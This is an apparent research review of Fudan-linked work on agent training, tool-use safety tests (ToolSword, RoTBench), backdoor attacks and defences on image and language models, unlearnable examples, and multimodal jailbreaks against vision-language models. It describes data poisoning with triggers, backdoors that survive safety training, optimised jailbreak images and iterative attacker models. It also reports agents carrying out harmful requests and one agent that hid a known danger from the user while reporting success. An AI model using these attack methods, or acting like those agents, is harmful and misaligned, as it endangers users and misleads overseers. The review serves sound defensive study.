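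On SelfAware, Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 refused 72% of the unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-R1 64% and their own small model 91%. These rates can't be compared with GPT-4's 75.5% from 2023, because a refusal rate doesn't account for answerable questions that the model wrongly refuses.

In late 2025, some stronger models still seemed to have difficulty recognising when they lacked a fact. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes reasoning models that answered over 80% of its factual questions correctly but never abstained on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 declined some questions only after reasoning about them, typically after noting that it might need to search for the answer. GPT-5-mini showed encouraging signs of abstaining more, but the improvement was smaller at higher reasoning effort and in the generally stronger GPT-5 models.

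## Language-model agents and the safety of tool use

Guessing does more harm when the model is an agent that can act on its guesses. Fudan's language group has worked on agents since 2023, training more capable ones and testing how they fail.

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, divides an agent into a brain, perception and action. The brain is mainly a language model, which stores knowledge, reasons and plans. Perception supplies it with text, images, sound or other sensor data. Action covers everything the agent does in response, from writing text to using software tools or moving a robot's arm. In a garden-watering agent, perception would read the moisture sensor, the brain would decide that the soil was too dry, and action would open the valve. The framework is mostly useful for sorting a large literature.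 The survey's main discussion of risks, including misuse, unemployment and threats to humanity's well-being, takes up only about two pages.

### Imitation, then practice

The group's next large project was a training ground. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, put 14 environments behind one interface, among them a shopping site, household chores described in text, simulated science experiments, Wordle and tools for looking up films and weather. In each environment, the agent writes a short thought and an action, reads the result and continues. (The security lab's self-replication experiments also relied on scaffolding of this kind.)

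Training had an imitation stage followed by practice:

- The team collected 6,130 successful records of tasks, made by crowd workers and by strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo.
- It fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B to imitate these records step by step.
- The resulting agent attempted a larger set of tasks, once each, and the environment scored every attempt.
- The team fine-tuned the agent on its own successes together with the original records. It ran this cycle of practice and training four times.

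The training objective in the last step is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(e,u,\tau)\,\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid e,u)\right]$$

where τ is the agent's attempt at instruction u in environment e. The reward r is 1 for complete success and 0 for anything less. Failed attempts therefore drop out, and what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on attempts that worked.

The trained agent beat GPT-4-Turbo on 4 of 11 tasks. It scored 76.5 to GPT-4-Turbo's 15.5 on the shopping site and 88 to 67.5 on the household chores. But it scored only 12 on Wordle, where GPT-4-Turbo scored 88, and it lost on all three tasks that involved calling tools. A version that had imitated 14,485 records without any practice did worse than the trained agent on seven tasks, but led it by 74 to 38 on the science experiments.

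Practice helped mainly because it exposed the agent to new tasks. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, practice on only the tasks from the imitation stage raised the score from 69.3 to 70.7, while practice on the full set raised it to 82.9.

### Reinforcement learning with longer and longer attempts

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, dropped the imitation stage and trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning alone. They used five environments and compared GRPO with another algorithm in three of them. GRPO did better in all three.

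The main difficulty was deciding how many turns to allow per attempt. In a web-search environment, agents with a limit of ten turns improved quickly, but then their performance collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but the agents stopped improving. An untrained agent fills a long attempt with pointless actions, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which actions helped. The team's method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it at set points during training. The agent first becomes reliable at easy tasks and then gets enough turns to explore, backtrack and recover from mistakes.

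| Model | WebArena (websites) | Web search | TextCraft (crafting game) | BabyAI | SciWorld (science experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as an agent | 9.8 | 18.8 | 42 | 66.7 | 1.5 |
| Same model, ordinary RL | 22 | 34 | 89 | 92.2 | 50.5 |
| Same model, ScalingInter-RL | 26 | 38.3 | 91 | 96.7 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 26.5 | 77 | 88.9 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 36.5 | 94 | 87.8 | 12.5 |
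| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 49.5 | 93 | 94.4 | 41.5 |

The gains are large. The 7-billion-parameter model beats a model ten times its size in every environment, and its average score is close to o3's (61.8 against 62.5), although o3 scores higher in three of the five environments. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, the WebArena percentages are consistent with a test of 50 tasks, so Gemini's lead there would be a single task.

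The comparison also favours the Fudan model because it was trained in the same environments. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do well "within in-domain settings" and list transfer to new environments and unfamiliar tools as future work. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn a particular task by trial and error, but weaker evidence that it has become a better agent in general.

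In the recorded attempts, the untrained model, asked to subscribe to a popular post on a Pittsburgh forum, clicked the same text repeatedly, though nothing changed. The trained agent hit a "Page not found" error, went back, searched for the forum and subscribed. In other attempts, trained agents clicked, hovered and scrolled for no reason, or answered a science question from memory instead of running the experiment. These habits did no harm in a simulation, but an unnecessary click on a live website could place an order.

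### Three places where tool use can go wrong

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSword*, tested agents in situations where the request, the choice of tool or the tool's answer was unsafe.

Suppose a user asks what petrol cost in New York on Monday. The agent should accept this harmless request, but it should refuse to explain how to steal petrol from a neighbour's car. The agent then chooses a tool. If someone has swapped the names of two tools, "Get_Weather" might return petrol prices, and the agent can only notice this by reading the descriptions. Finally, the tool may return two different prices for that Monday, and a careful agent would tell the user that they conflict. The earlier steps are only an illustration, but the ToolSword team used a petrol question like this to test the last one. None of the models recognised the conflict, and they tended to report whichever figures came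 first.

The team wrote two scenarios for each stage and judged the results by hand. Each scenario had 55 cases, except that the team ran its 55 jailbreak requests through three different disguises. It tested 11 models: ChatGLM-3, three sizes of Qwen-chat, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and five models trained specially for tool use. Two of those five couldn't take part in the last stage. The table shows how often they failed, with the three jailbreaks averaged:

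| Stage | Scenario | All models | GPT-4 | ChatGLM-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Openly harmful request | 63% | 64% | 15% | 4% |
| Request | Harmful request in a jailbreak | 62% | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| Choice of tool | Swapped tool names | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Choice of tool | Description warns of a danger | 82% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Tool's answer | Harmful text | 91% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
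| Tool's answer | Wrong or conflicting facts | 96% | 100% | 100% | 29% |

GPT-4 carried out 64% of the openly harmful requests. It removed the harmful part and did the rest in another 31% of cases, and refused outright in about 5%. To test whether access to tools caused these failures, Ye and colleagues gave the GPT models the same requests in ordinary conversation. With one jailbreak, which hides the request in computer code, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 13% of the time without tools and 100% with them. This is strong evidence that access to tools can make a model less likely to refuse.

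The failures in choosing tools don't come from a simple lack of skill either. The GPT models always picked the right tool when the names weren't swapped. In the other scenario, GPT-4 used the tool every time, even though its description warned of a danger, such as introducing a virus. Larger models weren't safer here. Qwen-chat's failure rate rose from 55% at 7 billion parameters to 87% at 72 billion, even though the largest version was the best of all 11 models at refusing openly harmful requests.

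The evidence from the last stage is more mixed. When a tool returned harmful text, most models passed it on to the user. But GPT-4 also repeated 87% of such sentences when simply asked to, so the tool may have made little difference. The evidence on wrong facts is more convincing, because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered all the common-sense questions correctly without tools but accepted false answers when a tool gave them. People failed in 29% of these cases, the same share of questions they got wrong without a tool, so the false answers don't seem to have misled them.

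A low failure rate can mean that a model is too weak to finish a task. ChatGLM-3, the smallest model, looks safest in several rows of the table, but Ye and colleagues found that it identified the danger in only about 2% of its responses to harmful text. In 27% it stopped after receiving the tool's output. Improving its tool use might therefore make it more dangerous.

With 55 cases per scenario, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's 64% is wide, from about 50% to 75%, but the small sample hardly affects the results near 100%. A bigger limitation is that the team tested each stage separately. In real use, an agent might choose a risky tool and then catch the problem in its output, or one mistake might lead to another.

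### Misspelt and misleading tool names

A month earlier, much the same team had studied ordinary flaws in how tools are named, rather than safety risks. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 105 user requests and 568 tools and altered the names of the tools and their parameters (the details a tool needs, such as a city or a date). They kept the original descriptions, so a careful reader could still work out what each tool did.

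The changes ranged from typing errors to reversed names, random letters and names shuffled between tools. In the hardest setting, which altered both kinds of name, GPT-4's rate of choosing the right tool fell from 80% to 58%, while the rate for three university students fell only from 89% to 86%. The test doesn't cover noisy descriptions, because Ye and colleagues had found that models rely more on names than on the documentation.

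After choosing a tool, an agent must also select the right parameters and fill them in correctly. With clean names, GPT-4 got all three steps right in 40% of cases, compared with 74% for the students.

GPT-4 chose the right tool more often when tool names were reversed or random (84%) than when they contained small typing errors (77%). When a tool was called "predOict_aTge", the GPT models tended to correct it to "predict_age", which didn't exist. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's errors in choosing tools whose names had small typing errors. Scaffolding that accepted near matches could fix most of these, but it could also confuse tools with similar names.

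Shuffled names are more dangerous because the wrong name belongs to a real tool. GPT-4 chose correctly in 60% of the cases at the level with shuffling, but half of all cases at that level only had altered parameters. If GPT-4 did as well on that half as it did with clean names, it chose correctly in about 40% of the cases with shuffled names. That is poor but much better than the 0% in ToolSword, so the failure rate depends heavily on which names the testers swap.

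To make models less sensitive to names, the team trained RoTLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-2-7B, on 22,747 examples, nearly half with altered names. It chose the right tool 76% of the time with clean names and 64% in the hardest setting, a smaller drop than GPT-4's.

### Capability and safety in the same group

ToolSword also tested RoTLLaMA. The model handled swapped names best, but it still failed in 67% of cases, and it carried out every openly harmful request. The team had started from a version of LLaMA-2 without chat training and taught it to use tools reliably, not to refuse requests, and its better tool use did not make its behaviour safer.

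Five people, including Ye, Gui, Qi Zhang and Huang, worked on both ToolSword and the 2025 reinforcement learning project. In ToolSword, they argue that models are already capable enough in safe conditions, and that practical applications should focus mainly on improving safety. They also note that a weaker model may do less harm only because it is less useful. This is a reasonable argument against keeping agents incompetent to make them safer, but it doesn't explain why the same group should make agents more competent before making them safer.

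*AgentGym-RL* proposes future work on transfer to new environments, longer and more physical tasks, and training several agents together, but not on safety. The reward measures only how far the agent completed its task, so training doesn't discourage damage unless the environment counts it as failure.

However, the same kind of training can include safety. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared models trained to resist only harmful users with models trained to resist malicious tool outputs as well. Training against harmful users alone helped against some malicious outputs but left clear gaps, and training against both worked best. This fits ToolSword's finding that tool outputs are a separate source of danger. A protective prompt also blocked malicious tools but made the models much less useful.

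### Newer agents and known dangers

ToolSword tested models that are now old, so its near-total failure rates probably don't describe current ones. On 150 different scenarios in *AURA-Eval* (2026), frontier models acted unsafely 17% to 19% of the time and open-weight models about 42%. All the models did much worse when the scenario offered no safe way forward. Removing the instruction to write down a thought before acting raised the unsafe rates by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points, so reasoning seems to help somewhat.

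But an agent can reason correctly and still do harm. Ye and colleagues concluded from the ignored warnings that models didn't fully grasp the risks of using a tool. They recorded only which tool a model picked, so they couldn't tell whether it had missed the warning or noticed it and carried on. *SEAM* (2026) examined the reasoning of agents that operate a computer's screen. In one case, an agent wrote that the MRI scan it was booking would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking and reported success without telling the user about the danger. Depending on the model, agents that reasoned before acting wrote down the conflict in roughly 50% to 87% of their harmful runs, while agents that didn't reason first almost never mentioned it.

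*MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a second model that reads an agent's thought and, if the thought ignores a risk, rewrites it to pursue the user's goal safely. This could help an agent that has overlooked a warning in a tool's description. It might do less for the agent with the MRI booking, which had already written down the danger.

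## Backdoor defences and unlearnable training data

The agents in ToolSword failed because of requests and tool outputs they received while working. A backdoor attack starts earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. Xingjun Ma has studied this problem since before he joined Fudan. He co-wrote two of the three defences below, and the first paper on unlearnable examples, while at Deakin University in Australia. By then he was already publishing with Yu-Gang Jiang and Jingjing Chen, and their work together included a 2020 paper on backdoors in video recognition models.

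### A mark and a false label

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images from the other nine classes, pastes a tiny black-and-white checkerboard into the corner of each and relabels them all "truck". As with the stop signs and yellow squares described earlier, the model still learns to classify normal pictures, but it also learns to label pictures with the checkerboard "truck". The checkerboard always appears with that label, which is a much easier pattern to learn than what a truck looks like.

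In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) varied the number of poisoned images. With only 250, four of six attacks made the model put nearly 100% of marked test images in the attacker's class. With 5,000, the checkerboard attack succeeded on every marked test image, and the model still classified 85% of clean test images correctly. The same network trained on clean data scored 89%, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

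Relabelled images are fairly easy to spot by eye. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

### Repairing a model with a teacher

One early defence deletes neurons (units of the network) that hardly respond to clean images, since these may be the ones the trigger activates. The defender starts with the least active and stops when accuracy falls too far. In tests reported in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), this cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, but a traffic-sign backdoor still worked 35% of the time.

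Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tried to repair the neurons instead of deleting them. The first author, Yige Li, was at Xidian University, and the team also included researchers from Melbourne, Illinois, Ant Group and Deakin. The method, NAD, needs the finished model and some clean images, 5% of the training set in the main tests:

- The defender copies the backdoored model and fine-tunes the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher.
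- The original model, the student, then trains on the same images. It has to label them correctly and also match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows which parts of a picture produce the strongest responses. Each layer of the network has many channels, which respond to different patterns, and the map adds up their squared responses at each spot. If two channels respond with strengths 3 and 4 at the checkerboard and 1 and 2 at a bird's wing, the map shows 25 and 5. The full loss is

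$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|} \right\|$$

where A is the attention map, F_T and F_S are the teacher's and student's responses at layer l, and β sets how much the match counts.

After fine-tuning alone, six attacks still succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 7% after NAD. It's odd that a partly repaired teacher produces a student better than itself. Li and colleagues suggest that summing across channels lets the correction reach backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate. But when responses are squared, a neuron with zero response gets zero gradient, so this explanation can only hold for neurons that respond at least slightly.

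NAD also depends on having enough clean data. With 1% of the training set instead of 5%, attacks still succeeded 36% of the time. If training goes on too long, the student starts to copy the teacher's remaining faults. The team also chose a different β for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. The team advises raising β until accuracy on clean images drops to the lowest acceptable level.

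### Training safely on poisoned data

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from October 2021, is for a defender who has a poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. Li was still at Xidian and Ma at Deakin. The method relies on the checkerboard rule being easy to learn. In six of nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell almost to zero within two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell steadily.

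For the first 20 of 100 passes, ABL widens this gap by replacing each image's loss ℓ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - 0.5)\cdot \ell$$

A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Training lowers the loss as usual when it is above 0.5, but the sign flips below that point, so training raises the loss again. The loss on clean images therefore tends to stay around 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned images falls well below it because the model learns them so quickly.

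The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, the model learns the other images and unlearns the isolated ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images and ABL isolates 500 of them, the other 4,500 stay in the main set and still reinforce the backdoor. But both loss terms are averages, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each image in the main set, and the 500 together have about 11 times the weight of the 4,500. All 5,000 link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning the 500 weakens the link for all of them.

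Li and colleagues claim that ABL models perform as well as models trained on clean data, which slightly overstates their results. On CIFAR-10, ABL models averaged 84.8% accuracy across the ten attacks, against 89.1% for ordinary training on clean data. ABL did worse against attacks that blend a second picture into the whole image, probably because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. One of these attacks still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs. When the attacker poisoned 70% of the data, two of four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, though a dataset this heavily poisoned shouldn't be used for training.

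### Finding the neurons to remove

By May 2023 Ma was at Fudan and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, as was Jiang, and both worked with Li on a third defence. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start from a finished model and only 500 clean images. The method, RNP, has three steps:

- It trains the model to get the clean images wrong, until accuracy is close to guessing. This erases much of what the model knew about normal pictures but leaves the backdoor mostly intact. The damaged model tends to give every image the attacker's label, which reveals the target class.
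- It then tries to restore accuracy without changing the damaged weights. It may only turn down whole filters (groups of weights that detect one pattern), by multiplying each by a number m between 0 and 1.
- It goes back to the original model and deletes the filters whose m has fallen close to zero.

In symbols, the first two steps are

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\theta)], \qquad \min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\, m \odot \hat\theta)]$$

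The team attributes this to the model reusing backdoor neurons to make up for the clean ones it has lost, but there may be a simpler explanation. The damaged model's main error is predicting the attacker's class. The second step can only turn filters down, so the quickest way to reduce that error is to silence the filters that cause it.

Removing 41 neurons cut the checkerboard attack's success rate from 100% to 0.2%. The table lists each method's CIFAR-10 results from its own paper, except that one of NAD's six attacks used traffic sign images instead.

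| | NAD | ABL | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | finished model, 5% clean data | the poisoned training set | finished model, 1% clean data |
| Attacks tested | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Average attack success, before → after | 99.0% → 7.2% | 97.7% → 7.7% | 96.3% → 5.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images, before → after | 83.5% → 80.8% | 83.6% → 84.8% | 93.5% → 92.2% |
| Highest remaining attack success | 19.6% | 29.8% | 15.2% |

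These averages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different attacks and networks. Defences also tend to look best in the paper that introduces them. Fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 67% in the NAD tests, and NAD left 20% in the ABL tests, with 59% for one attack. Xia, Wang and colleagues at East China Normal University also reported in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph* (2022) that NAD leaves a non-negligible success rate and lowers accuracy, and they proposed a replacement. Newer attacks explain some of this, but researchers probably also tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

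Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP struggles when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data or less. This is its most serious limitation. The ABL experiments had already shown that poisoning 0.5% is enough for several attacks, so a careful attacker would probably choose a rate at which RNP works badly. RNP also fails on small, efficient networks, and more clean data can make it worse. Against two attacks that cover the whole image, using 5,000 clean images instead of 500 or fewer cut accuracy from nearly 90% to under 30%, perhaps because RNP then removed clean neurons too.

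### Poisoned pictures with captions

Newer image models often learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, with no fixed classes. CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers and is trained so that the lists for matching pairs are close together. An attacker can poison such a dataset by buying expired web addresses that it still links to and putting new pictures there.

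In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for poisoned image-text pairs in CC3M, a public dataset. They could still download 2.3 million of its pairs. Poisoning 0.01% of these, about 230, was enough for a small patch to trigger the backdoor every time on one type of network. Ma was the only Fudan author. Huang and Erfani were at the University of Melbourne, and Li had moved to Singapore Management University.

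ABL's test did very badly here. For the patch attack, it ranked a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one only 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP's loss for a pair depends on which other pairs are in the same batch, and the researchers suspect that this noise hides the signal.

They had more success with a standard test for outliers. Poisoned pictures all contain the trigger, so the model places them close to each other and far from everything else. A random batch of 1,024 pairs will rarely contain two of them, which leaves a poisoned picture without close neighbours. The score compares a picture q with its k nearest neighbours:

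$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If this distance is 0.9 for a picture and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, while a typical clean picture scores around 1.

On the patch attack, this test scored 99.9%, but poisoned pairs are so rare that it still flags mostly clean ones. If 0.14% of clean pairs look more suspicious than a typical poisoned pair, there are over 3,000 false alarms for about 230 real cases. These false alarms are tolerable because a defender can discard a lot of data with little harm. When the team removed the most suspicious 10% and retrained, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and accuracy hardly changed. Many of the other outliers were useless, such as images containing only the text "this image is no longer available".

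Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four processors. But the defender first has to train a model on the poisoned data, which took about 100 processor-hours, and after scoring has to train a new one on the remaining data. The test was also weaker on a second type of network, where it scored only about 71% against a clean-label attack, though this is less worrying because the attack worked only 19% of the time.

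The search also turned up 798 copies of similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues suspected that these had created a backdoor by accident. They searched for a pattern that would make a model recognise the cake in any picture, and found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% on a public model trained on a larger dataset. This fits their suspicion, but such a search can sometimes find a pattern that works on a clean model too.

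### Backdoors in language models

In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a topic or a phrase such as "current year: 2024". Anthropic researchers had found that such backdoors can survive safety training, including RLHF. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attacks on six kinds of model in over 200 experiments. Ma and Yunhan Zhao were at Fudan, Li was in Singapore and Huang was in Melbourne. The team calls BackdoorLLM the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind, while *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors, describes it as one of the first.

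Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often models answered harmful requests, averaged over these five attacks for the backdoored versions:

| Model | Original model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 58% | 89% |

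The 13-billion-parameter Llama is the most worrying case, because anyone testing it without the trigger would think it was as safe as the original. The backdoor made little difference to Mistral, since the original already answered most harmful requests. The figures for the two original Llama 2 models are rough, because they appear to come from a test of only 19 prompts.

A backdoor that makes the model refuse when the trigger appears was just as easy to plant, and worked 83% to 92% of the time on average. Steering the sentiment of an answer was harder, and the "2024" trigger worked in only 5% to 13% of cases.

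Larger models can be more or less vulnerable than smaller ones, depending on the attack. Editing a few weights gave a nearly perfect backdoor in GPT-2 but barely worked in Llama 3 8B. Another attack leaves the model unchanged and adds worked examples with a false reasoning step to the prompt. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B copied the false step in 83% of its answers but reached the attacker's intended wrong answer in only 9%, while Llama 3 70B reached it in 84%. The smaller model apparently made arithmetic errors after copying the false step, so its answers were still wrong but usually not the ones the attacker intended.

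The team also tried seven defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One of them, CleanGen, checks the model's words against those of a second model as it writes. It cut the refusal backdoor's average success rate from 84% to 0.1%. For the jailbreak backdoors, the average success rate was still 42% with CleanGen and 83% to 86% with five other defences.

The published table appears to contain a copying error that makes these five defences look slightly useful. It gives the undefended jailbreak rate as 96%, but all five figures behind that average are identical to the results for a different task, sentiment classification, and the main jailbreak results average 84%. If this is an error, the five defences did essentially nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that some defences weaken the model's safety training as they remove the backdoor, which would help explain the difference between the refusal and jailbreak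 results. The attack has to teach a model to refuse harmless questions, but the model can already write harmful answers, so a jailbreak backdoor only has to switch off its refusals.

### Making photographs useless for training

Unlearnable examples use this kind of tampering to protect the owner of the pictures. Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced the method in *Unlearnable Examples* (January 2021). They were at Melbourne, Deakin and Peking University at the time, so this work too came to Fudan with Ma.

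An attack on a finished model uses noise that raises its error. Unlearnable examples use noise δ that lowers the error during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The limit ε is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The program trains a stand-in model f for a few steps, then nudges each pixel in whichever direction lowers the loss. It alternates between the two until the stand-in makes hardly any errors on the altered pictures.

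As with reward models, the correction in each training step is proportional to one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the noise raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.99, the correction shrinks to a fortieth of its original size, and the model learns almost nothing from the face in the photograph.

When the team added noise to every training image in CIFAR-10, accuracy on normal test images fell from 95% to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell to 16% when every image in a class had the same noise. The noise also worked on network types other than the stand-in network.

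In practice, only some people would protect their pictures. A model trained with 80% of the images altered still reached 87% accuracy, compared with 84% for a model trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered pictures contributed very little, as their owners want, but the noise did almost nothing to stop the company from building a good model.

The results with faces are more useful to an individual. The team altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of over 10,000. The trained model recognised those 50 in only 16% of new, unaltered photographs, and everyone else in 86%. But many systems compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. The model still did this well for the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

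### How the protection fails

Huang and colleagues describe their noise as resistant to common filtering methods, but in their own tests, standard ways of altering images during training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 59% at best, and adversarial training brought it back to 79%. Adversarial training alters each picture to raise the model's error as much as possible, then trains the model on the result. It lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean data, so 79% may be most of the accuracy it could have achieved.

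*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains the failure. The noise lowers the loss on the picture as posted, but small further changes can raise the loss again, which gives the model something to learn. The proposed fix adds a third step to the optimisation so that the noise keeps the loss low even after the worst such changes. This should protect against the changes it was designed for, but a company could presumably try larger ones and accept lower accuracy.

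The original noise also depends on the labels. A woman might prepare her photographs expecting a company to sort them by person, but it might sort them by age or hairstyle instead. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) found that existing noise fails when the trainer chooses different labels, because it fits the original ones too closely. It proposes tying the noise to groups of similar pictures that form during training whatever the labels are. Something like this seems necessary for models such as CLIP, which have no class labels.

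Better noise can't protect photographs that are already online, because the owner has to choose the noise before posting them. A company that has saved the pictures can wait for a method that defeats it. The company could also look for altered pictures by their unusually low loss, much as ABL looks for poisoned ones, but if it then discarded them, it wouldn't train on them, which is what the owner wanted.

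## Safety tests of vision-language and text-to-image models

Fudan's vision group studies backdoors and unlearnable examples, which change what a model learns, as well as attacks on trained models, in which the attacker controls only the input. Since 2024, much of the work on trained models has dealt with vision-language and text-to-image models.

### How an image gets around safety training

MiniGPT-4, an open research model, uses the common design described earlier, in which a language model processes a picture as lists of numbers alongside the words of the question. These lists needn't match any word in the model's vocabulary, so a model whose safety training mostly used typed requests may never have learned to refuse harmful requests in this form.

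An attacker also has finer control over a picture than over a sentence. Text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and check whether the result is better. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, as in other adversarial examples, so the attacker can improve a picture gradually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) links new kinds of jailbreak to continuous image input.

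A vision-language model combines the image and the text before it answers, so checking them separately may miss a request that is dangerous only in combination. For example, a text filter will classify "How do I make what's in the picture?" as harmless, and an image filter may detect only an ordinary object.

### An attack with full access to the model

In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) attacked MiniGPT-4 using its weights. They first adjusted an image of random noise to make hateful output more likely. They then adjusted the image and a short string of text together so that the model would start its answer by agreeing to the request. They tested the same image and string on 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used for the adjustment. People, rather than a program that looks for key phrases, judged the answers.

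| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Text only, aimed at agreement | 50% |
| Image only, aimed at hateful output | 64% |
| Image only, aimed at agreement | 83% |
| Image and text together | 96% |

MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, since it answered 37 of the 100 requests without an attack. But the combined attack failed on at most four of the other 63. The gap between 50% and 83% for attacks with the same aim supports the idea that images are easier to optimise than text.

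Fine control isn't the whole explanation, though. The attack got weaker when the team replaced the string of text with a second image. On a different set of 40 requests, the two-image attack succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with about 91% for an image and text. The researchers suspect that two images with the same aim distract the model from the user's request, because it often agreed twice or stopped after agreeing.

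The attack also transferred poorly to other models. The image and string it produces look close to gibberish, and their effect depends on the weights of one model. The attack is therefore mainly a threat to models that anyone can download.

Optimised images can also affect robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for images that make such a model stop responding to instructions. The attack worked 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four robotics benchmarks, and a single image could block many different instructions. Stopping can be dangerous, for example if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. Attacking a real robot is probably harder than altering a benchmark's images, because the attacker would have to get the image in front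 of the robot's camera and make it work despite changes in light and angle.

### One model attacking another

*IDEATOR* (2024), by researchers at Fudan, Huawei and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an attack that requires access only to the target model's answers. A vision-language model acts as the attacker and writes a prompt and a description of a picture. An image generator draws the picture, and the target receives it with the prompt. The attacking model then uses the target's answer to revise its approach. The pictures show recognisable scenes or words instead of noise, so different models can interpret them in much the same way.

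With MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded on 94 of 100 requests, after 5.34 queries on average. People again judged the answers. The team allowed up to 21 tries per request, in seven separate lines of attack with three rounds each. With only one try, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the plain request, so most of the 94% came from repeated tries. A fairer comparison would also send the plain request up to 21 times, since a model that answers with some randomness may eventually comply.

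The transfer results are stronger evidence that the prompts themselves work. The team sent the pairs made for MiniGPT-4 to three other models. Success rose from 7% to 82% on LLaVA, from 12% to 88% on InstructBLIP and from 16% to 75% on Meta's Chameleon, although these rates may also count several tries per request. Images alone did about as well as text alone on MiniGPT-4 (85% and 86%), so the image seems to be an additional route for this kind of attack rather than an especially weak point.

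The team then used the method to build VLJailbreakBench, a set of 3,654 image-text pairs based on 916 harmful requests. For the harder part, Google's Gemini attacked GPT-4o mini, and the team kept only pairs that had worked. It tested 11 models on these pairs in February 2025, including:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 71% |
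| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% |

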